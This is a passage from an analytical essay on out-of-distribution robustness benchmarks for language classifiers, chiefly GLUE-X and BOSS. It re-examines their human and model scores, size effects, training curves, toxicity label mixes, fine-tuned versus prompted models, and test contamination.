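Dropping CoLA, one of the eight tasks, would thus close about 40% of the gap between people and the best model. That doesn't justify dropping it, because judging grammar is a real language skill and the model's low score may reveal a real weakness. But people's lead ranged from 21 points on CoLA to slightly below zero on STS-B and sentiment, so a reader who sees only the overall average could easily conclude, wrongly, that people were about 5 points better on most tasks.

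### Human scores that changed between versions

The paper's human scores are also less settled than their two decimal places imply. They average 81.31 on the shifted sets in the preprint and 80.14 in the published version. According to a note in the published version, the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP were still being adjusted. The models' scores on those tasks also differ between the versions, and by much more.

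| Task | People, preprint | People, published | ELECTRA-large, preprint | ELECTRA-large, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 83.47 | 86.53 | 71.40 | 78.74 |
| MRPC | 84.70 | 79.31 | 53.61 | 69.96 |
| QQP | 85.43 | 78.46 | 60.94 | 77.24 |

People lead by 24.5 points on QQP in the preprint but by only 1.2 in the published version. Averaged over all eight tasks, their lead is 11.6 points in the preprint and 5.5 in the published version. The published text mistakenly gives the average lead as 6.69, which is the difference between the preprint's human average and the published model average.

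The preprint also compares a human loss of 5.79 with a loss of 21.87 for ELECTRA-large, but the human figure is in points and the model's is a percentage of its ID score. As a percentage of the human ID score, the loss would be 6.6%.

Most of the large human advantage in the headline comparison comes from CoLA, whose shifted set is an exam dataset with a debatable labelling rule, and from three tasks whose human scores were not final. On the other four tasks, SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and STS-B, people averaged 84.5 on the shifted sets and ELECTRA-large averaged 83.3, though people scored 7 points higher on MNLI. The average loss under shift was 8.9 points for people and 8.8 for the model. The human loss may be too large because the annotators changed between the original and shifted sets, and four tasks are too few to show that the model transfers as well as people do.

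## Which conclusions changed after GLUE-X and BOSS

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues judged pretrained models moderately robust. By 2023, Yang and colleagues had found significant losses in every setting they tested, and Yuan and colleagues had argued that earlier tests may have overestimated robustness. Yet many of the models were the same. After training on SST-2, RoBERTa-large lost 2.8 points on IMDb in the 2020 study and the same amount on the four review datasets in GLUE-X. The overall conclusion became more negative because GLUE-X includes other tasks on which the same model did much worse, losing 27 points after training on MRPC's news sentences and 44 on the grammar task.

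| Claim | Before the suites | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models lose less than older ones | Yes, often much less | Neither suite tested the older models | Nothing |
| Pretrained models are robust | Moderately | Large average losses | Mostly the tests |
| Larger models lose less | Not for BERT or ALBERT | Slightly less in GLUE-X, more clearly in BOSS | Models and tests |
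| A better source score means a better shifted score | Often, but not on HANS | Usually, with exceptions in BOSS | Mostly the tests |
| Special training methods help | Hard to compare, since studies used different splits | Small, inconsistent gains | The tests |
| Prompted models handle shift better than fine-tuned ones | Not covered by the main studies | Yes in BOSS, no in GLUE-X | Models and tests |

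### Larger models and better pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT lost as much accuracy under shift as smaller ones. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, was less robust than BERT. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT. The researchers attributed this mainly to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 fine-tuned models and concluded that architecture mattered somewhat more than size. T5-small, with 60 million parameters, lost 18.6% of its score, while BERT-large, with 335 million, lost 21.0%. But in every family they tested, the largest version lost a smaller share than the standard one, which seems to contradict the 2020 finding.

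Most of the contradiction disappears when losses are measured in points instead of percentages. The table compares the largest version of each model with its base version (for GPT-2, the smallest).

| Family | Drop, largest version | Drop, base version | Gain in shifted score from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 14.6 | 18.1 | 6.8 |
| T5 | 14.9 | 15.9 | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16.2 | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| BART | 16.7 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
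| XLNet | 17.1 | 17.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 5.3 |
| BERT | 17.5 | 18.0 | 1.7 |

Except with ELECTRA, the extra size reduced the drop by about a point at most. Larger models did better on the shifted tests mainly because they did better overall. They were still the better choice for accuracy on new data.

The word "architecture" is also a little misleading, because the families differ in their pretraining data and objectives as well as in how their networks are built. The GLUE-X results therefore don't rule out the earlier explanation that varied pretraining data helps. The amount of data can't be the full explanation, though. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the older GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion.

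Model size matters more on BOSS. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned two T5 models, the larger with about 3 billion parameters. Excluding named entity recognition, where the smaller model was a DeBERTa, the larger T5 scored about the same as the smaller one on the four training sources but 3 to 4 points higher on the shifted sets. The gain is given as a range because the paper contains two sets of toxicity scores. Some of it probably comes from the choice of tests, since Yuan and colleagues picked shifted sets on which the smaller T5 scored low.

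Size alone did not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues tested models with up to about 13 billion parameters and still found large gaps on simple skill tests and on examples that people had edited slightly to change the correct answer.

### Predicting a shifted score from a source score

If models with better source scores reliably did better under shift, researchers could learn a lot about robustness from ordinary test sets. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation on most tasks. This may sound inconsistent with the 2020 finding that higher accuracy did not directly reduce the drop, but both can be true. Suppose that

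$$\text{shifted score}=a+b\times\text{source score}$$

The drop is then

$$\text{source score}-\text{shifted score}=(1-b)\times\text{source score}-a$$

If $b$ is less than 1, the drop grows as the source score rises. With $a=10$ and $b=0.6$, a model that scores 70 on its source gets 52 under shift, and one that scores 90 gets 64. The better model scores 12 points higher on the shifted data, but its drop is 26 points instead of 18.

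GLUE-X reports one exception, an inverse correlation between source and shifted scores on MRPC, where models that scored higher on MRPC tended to do worse on other paraphrase data. Its appendix instead describes the linear relation as extremely weak for both MRPC and QQP.

Neither description matches the published scores. Across the 19 fine-tuned models, the correlation between source and shifted scores is about 0.60 for MRPC and 0.71 for QQP, compared with 0.98 for MNLI. Models with higher source scores therefore tended to have higher shifted scores on both paraphrase tasks, though less consistently than on MNLI. The text may describe earlier results, since the models' scores on these two tasks changed a lot between the preprint and the published version. The inverse correlation on MRPC shouldn't count as an established finding.

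### Straight lines, bends and Vs in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues examined the same relation in more detail by plotting each model's shifted score against its source score. They varied the models' size, training time, amount of training data and the number of weights adjusted in training. They sorted the resulting graphs into three shapes and one exception.

| Shape | Where it appeared | As the source score rises | Their explanation |
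|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rising line | Sentiment, named entities, two toxicity sets | The shifted score rises more slowly | What the model learns carries over |
| Rising line with a bend | Question answering | The shifted score rises slowly, then quickly | The model learns accidental patterns before the task itself |
| V | NLI | The shifted score falls, then rises | The model first gets better at spotting shared words, then learns to look past them |
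| Falling line | Civil Comments to AdvCivil | The shifted score falls throughout | The model relies on accidental patterns that the altered comments remove |

The shape of the curve matters when forecasting from early results. In question answering, a researcher who stopped training too soon could conclude that a model hardly transfers, just before its score on shifted data starts to climb. If the curve is V-shaped, the same researcher might conclude that more training lowers that score.

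The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Every sentiment graph contains two lines, a flatter one mostly for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger versions. Yuan and colleagues classed these graphs as linear because both lines rise, but they could almost as easily have classed them as bent.

The BOSS paper checked the points by hand and removed outliers to make the fitted lines clearer. This makes the shapes look more certain than the raw results would. It matters most for the V-shaped fit, because a few unusual points near the bottom can decide whether the line appears to turn. Fitting the shapes on some training runs and checking whether they predict the rest would be safer.

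The V-shaped trend for ANLI is especially weak evidence. All its scores lie between about 28% and 38%, while guessing among three labels gives about 33%. Sampling alone is unlikely to produce a score of 28%, because with 3,200 test examples a score near 33% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. But people wrote ANLI's examples to mislead models, so a partly trained model could easily do worse than guessing. The later rise doesn't show that the models had learned much about inference, since even the best stayed close to chance.

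The explanations are also mostly untested. Yuan and colleagues did not check which words the models relied on at each stage. Yang and colleagues compared the words that models and people relied on, though not during training. They asked annotators to mark the words that justified a label, then removed words to see which ones affected each model's prediction. Agreement with the annotators was a poor guide to accuracy under shift. On sentiment, RoBERTa-large agreed with them least, with an average F1 score of 11.5, even though it was among the more accurate models on the shifted reviews. On NLI, it had the second-highest agreement.

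### Why one line may have fallen

The falling line for AdvCivil is the most surprising result because it implies that getting better at detecting toxic comments makes a model worse at detecting altered ones. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their scores for prompted models suggest a simpler one.

T0-3B, prompted without examples, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples from Civil Comments, scored 89.7% on Civil Comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil. The two models' scores on each dataset add up to about 100%, as they would if T0-3B called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B called almost every comment benign. In that case, about 10% of the Civil Comments test set and 80% of AdvCivil would be toxic.

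Such a difference could produce a falling line by itself. Let $h$ be the percentage of toxic comments that a model catches and $c$ the percentage of benign comments that it correctly lets through. Then

$$\text{Civil Comments}=0.1h+0.9c,\qquad \text{AdvCivil}=0.8h+0.2c$$

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of toxic comments and 80% of non-toxic ones, then becomes more reluctant to call comments toxic, so that the figures change to 70% and 90%. Its accuracy rises from 81% to 88% on Civil Comments, where most comments are non-toxic, and falls from 88% to 74% on AdvCivil, where most are toxic. Neither change involves altered spelling or distracting sentences.

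Separate scores for toxic and benign comments would show how much of the fall came from the mix of labels. Without them, it is hard to tell whether better training made the models less robust.

### One shifted test can't stand in for another

In 2025, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that does unusually well on one shifted test also does well on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2, two families of openly available models, on SNLI or MNLI and measured accuracy on seven other inference datasets at several points during training.

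All the scores tend to rise together as training improves a model, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each shifted score from the source score at the same moment, then examined what was left. If $s_t^d$ is the score on dataset $d$ at time $t$ and $f^d$ is the prediction, then

$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\text{source}}),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$$

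A positive $\rho$ means that models that do better than expected on one dataset also tend to do better than expected on the other.

The correlations between results on different datasets showed no consistent pattern. Results on the same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations were not stronger for larger models. Model rankings also depended on the test. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model by 16 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lost to it by 20 points on PAWS, so either test alone would have shown a clear but misleading winner.

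The models learned from at most 128 examples, so models with full training might behave more consistently. Still, the result supports testing on several datasets, as GLUE-X and BOSS do. It also makes the average over those datasets harder to interpret, because a model's performance on one may be a poor guide to its performance on another.

### Five training methods, one modest success

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods for making models more robust, and only FreeLB improved scores on more than half of BOSS's 20 datasets. During training, FreeLB makes small changes to the numbers that represent the words, chosen to make the model's task harder. It helped on 9 of the 15 shifted datasets, but the average gain over all 15 was only 0.9 points. Combining several models was the worst method and helped only on SemEval, while two methods that changed how training penalised errors had mixed results.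 The fifth method, which makes random edits to the training texts, has scores identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning on all four toxicity datasets, which may be a copying error. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues slightly improved RoBERTa-base's results on MNLI by training its final layer before the rest of the network. These small gains don't amount to a general solution, although better methods may have appeared since.

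### Fine-tuned and prompted models in 2023

The early robustness studies tested fine-tuned models. By 2023, researchers could compare these models with prompted ones such as OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models usually did better on data from the source they were trained on, but prompted models did better on most of the shifted sets.

In BOSS, a fine-tuned T5 scored 90.94% on Amazon reviews, while gpt-3.5-turbo, given instructions but no examples, scored 85.63%. On DynaSent, T5 scored 47.38% and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.46%. The two models' averages on the other tasks differ less sharply.

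| Task | Fine-tuned, source | Fine-tuned, shifted sets | gpt-3.5-turbo, same source | gpt-3.5-turbo, same shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 76.1 | 68.7 |
| NLI | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.8 | 48.9 |
| Named entities | 79.9 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 54.2 |

Averaged over the five tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo led by only 3 points on the shifted sets. Its advantage was large in sentiment and toxicity and small in NLI and question answering, and it trailed in named entity recognition. Even the toxicity advantage is doubtful, because gpt-3.5-turbo scored 80.6% on AdvCivil, about the same as a model that apparently labeled everything toxic.

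In GLUE-X, by contrast, fine-tuned T5-large outperformed gpt-3.5-turbo on the shifted test sets, averaging 72.8 against 66.9. It did better on six of the eight tasks, all except sentiment and grammar.

A fine-tuned T5 lost to gpt-3.5-turbo on most of the BOSS shifts but beat it on most of the GLUE-X shifts. The two benchmarks used different prompts, and Yang and colleagues warn that their GLUE-X comparison isn't entirely fair because the prompted model had no task training. The way Yuan and colleagues chose the BOSS tests probably also gave any other kind of model an advantage over T5.

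### Better transfer or freedom from Amazon's labels

Gpt-3.5-turbo's 27-point lead over T5 on DynaSent could mean that it generalized better to unfamiliar sentences. Or T5 could have learned to equate "neutral" with three-star Amazon reviews, while gpt-3.5-turbo used the word's everyday meaning, which happened to be closer to DynaSent's.

The sizes of the leads fit an explanation based on labels. They were 27 points on DynaSent and 18 on SemEval, where "neutral" differs most from Amazon's version, but only 2 on SST. However, T5 also scored lowest on DynaSent and SemEval, so better understanding of difficult texts would produce a similar pattern.

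Yuan and colleagues' experiments with examples in the prompt partly test whether labels were the main problem. If they were, adding Amazon reviews to the prompt should make the model worse on DynaSent, and adding DynaSent sentences should help much more.

| Model, tested on DynaSent | No examples | Amazon examples | DynaSent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 75.7 |

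Amazon examples raised both models' scores, and DynaSent's own examples raised them only a point or two more. This is some evidence against the label explanation. But the test is weak because a handful of reviews may not be enough to teach a model Amazon's rule, whereas T5 was trained on 30,000 of them.

*ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) reports that ELECTRA Large, the smaller model, beat the standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on SST and DynaSent after fine-tuning on a mixture of the two datasets. The training could have taught ELECTRA the datasets' labelling rules, their sentence style or both. Even so, a low score on DynaSent after training on Amazon doesn't establish a fixed limit on what a small model can do.

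Prompted models may need help with labelling rules too. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), the prompts included examples from the instructions that human annotators had used. Six of the ten prompted models improved noticeably when the prompt also contained examples from the dataset itself, by up to 0.048 on a macro-F1 scale that runs from 0 to 1. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, so that rare emotions count as much as common ones.)

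Better transfer and less reliance on Amazon's labels probably both contributed to the lead on DynaSent. If annotators relabelled the same sentences under both datasets' labelling rules, researchers could also give a prompted model each rule in turn and see whether its answers changed to match.

### What counts as shifted for a prompted model

For a fine-tuned model, the source is the labelled dataset used to train it, but a model prompted without examples has no such source. The 11-point difference between gpt-3.5-turbo's scores on Amazon and DynaSent is therefore closer to a rough measure of how much harder DynaSent was for a model not trained specifically on Amazon, and isn't a source drop in the usual sense.

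On that view, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain T5's failure, because T5 lost 43.6 points between the same two datasets, about four times as much as gpt-3.5-turbo. The extra loss could come from poor transfer, different labels or the way Yuan and colleagues chose the dataset. If gpt-3.5-turbo had already seen DynaSent, its score would also make the dataset look easier than it is.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets are really OOD for large language models, because the models learned from so much public text. Yang and colleagues also note that nobody can define the shift properly while companies keep the pretraining data secret.

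When test examples appear in the training data, researchers call it contamination. Suppose a model would get 70% of a shifted test right, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of it. If $m$ is the memorised share and $a$ the accuracy on the rest, its score is

$$m+(1-m)a=0.2+0.8\times0.7=76\%$$

If the model scores 80% on an uncontaminated source test, its drop looks like 4 points instead of 10. Contamination of the source test would instead make the drop look too large.

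Review datasets are particularly exposed to test data contamination because web pages often show a film review beside the reviewer's rating. A model could therefore be trained on both the text and its label even if nobody added IMDb's test file to the training data.

In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama 2 models and Mixtral on medical cases and on product reviews from Flipkart, one of the sources in GLUE-X. They explicitly assume that both datasets are out-of-distribution for these models. The assumption may be right, but nothing in the study would show if it were wrong, and without it the scores measure only performance on these two datasets. They also used only 300 Flipkart reviews, all between 150 and 160 characters long, and 100 medical cases.

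Boglioni and colleagues looked for contamination using two methods that search a model's behaviour for signs of memorised text. Most of the results were inconclusive, but the team took the tests to suggest that the models had not simply memorised the shifted test sets.

The cleaner option is to test a model on texts written after its training data ends. Yuan and colleagues call this shift in time the only confirmed shift for large language models. New texts prevent the model from relying on memorised answers, but they may differ little from its training data. For example, a film review from next month may be nearly identical in style to one from last year.

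How much each test question should count also depends on the model's intended use. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that averaging scores assumes every question is equally representative of what users will ask. They grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then changed the questions' weights. On four benchmarks, including ANLI, this shifted scores by as much as 10% and moved models by up to five places in the rankings. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so no one set of weights is correct.

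### Where the tests and scores stand in 2026

The BOSS and GLUE-X scores for prompted models are out of date. The OpenAI models tested in both suites date from 2022 and 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Full results on either suite for the leading models of 2026 don't seem to be public, so it's unclear how much of the 2023 gap remains.

Researchers still cite the suites. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) uses BOSS as its example of an OOD robustness test. It says the suite measures how models trained on one distribution perform on another. That description fits a fine-tuned T5 much better than a general-purpose model with undisclosed training data.

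Some newer tests that are also labelled OOD robustness measure something narrower. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, evaluated over 50 language models on a range of safety and security tests. Their OOD robustness test uses only sentences from the film reviews in SST-2, rewritten with misspellings or in the style of tweets, the Bible, Shakespeare or Romantic poetry. The subject and the task stay the same. They report that open models can match or beat proprietary ones on OOD robustness, but this result covers only classifying rewritten film reviews.

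The rewriting can also change the correct label. One original sentence praises a film as a "refreshingly serious look at young women", but one of the Shakespearean versions says "a soberly sad look on young women", which is no longer clearly praise. If the original label was positive, a model that calls the new version negative is marked wrong, and this error lowers its measured robustness.

The older review tests have little left to measure, and IMDb clearly can't separate good models from each other any more. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) prompted nine open models on IMDb, and all of them scored between 95% and 97%, about the same as T5-11B after fine-tuning on SST-2. The estimates for the nine models are rough, since each model saw only 100 reviews.

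Ashury-Tahan and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models give the same answer when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as different wording or extra random characters. They tried 24 versions of each prompt. On IMDb, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If a model with 96% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would be right on all 24 only

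$$0.96^{24}\approx38\%$$

of the time. Across six datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in consistency. They concluded that robustness largely follows from being good at a task, and that researchers may not need to measure it as much.

That conclusion covers rewording but not changes of meaning, which the paper lists as outside its scope. A model can give the same wrong answer to all 24 versions of a prompt. T5 trained on Amazon might have labeled the same tweets neutral under every rewording and still have disagreed with SemEval's annotators. Consistency also varied between models with similar accuracy. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two of OpenAI's open models were within a point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the examples and the other on 56%.

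They also argued that contamination was unlikely to explain consistency across so many versions. This argument is more convincing for memorised exact prompts than for memorised reviews, because a model that remembers a review's rating could give the same answer however the instruction is worded.

Recent comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted models don't point to one winner either:

- **South Slavic languages:** *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned model on sentiment without seeing any examples. Fine-tuned models were better than most of them at identifying topics and genres.
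- **Turkish:** In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), fine-tuned models did best overall at sorting texts into positive, negative and neutral.
- **English topics:** *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with GPT-4o and Claude on four datasets. On DBpedia, which has a fixed set of categories, prompting with examples did not beat the best fine-tuned model. Prompting cost $463 to $2,702 per million requests, against $7 to $11 for fine-tuned models.
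- **Emotions in app reviews:** In the 2026 study of app reviews, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash beat every fine-tuned model, with a macro-F1 of 0.642. The prompted models were between ten and a thousand times slower.

These studies help people decide whether to train a model when they already have labelled examples of the task. They provide much less evidence about the situation BOSS tested, where the labelled examples come from a different source. A shop with thousands of labelled reviews might sensibly choose the cheap fine-tuned model, then find that it fails on tweets, which the shop never labelled.
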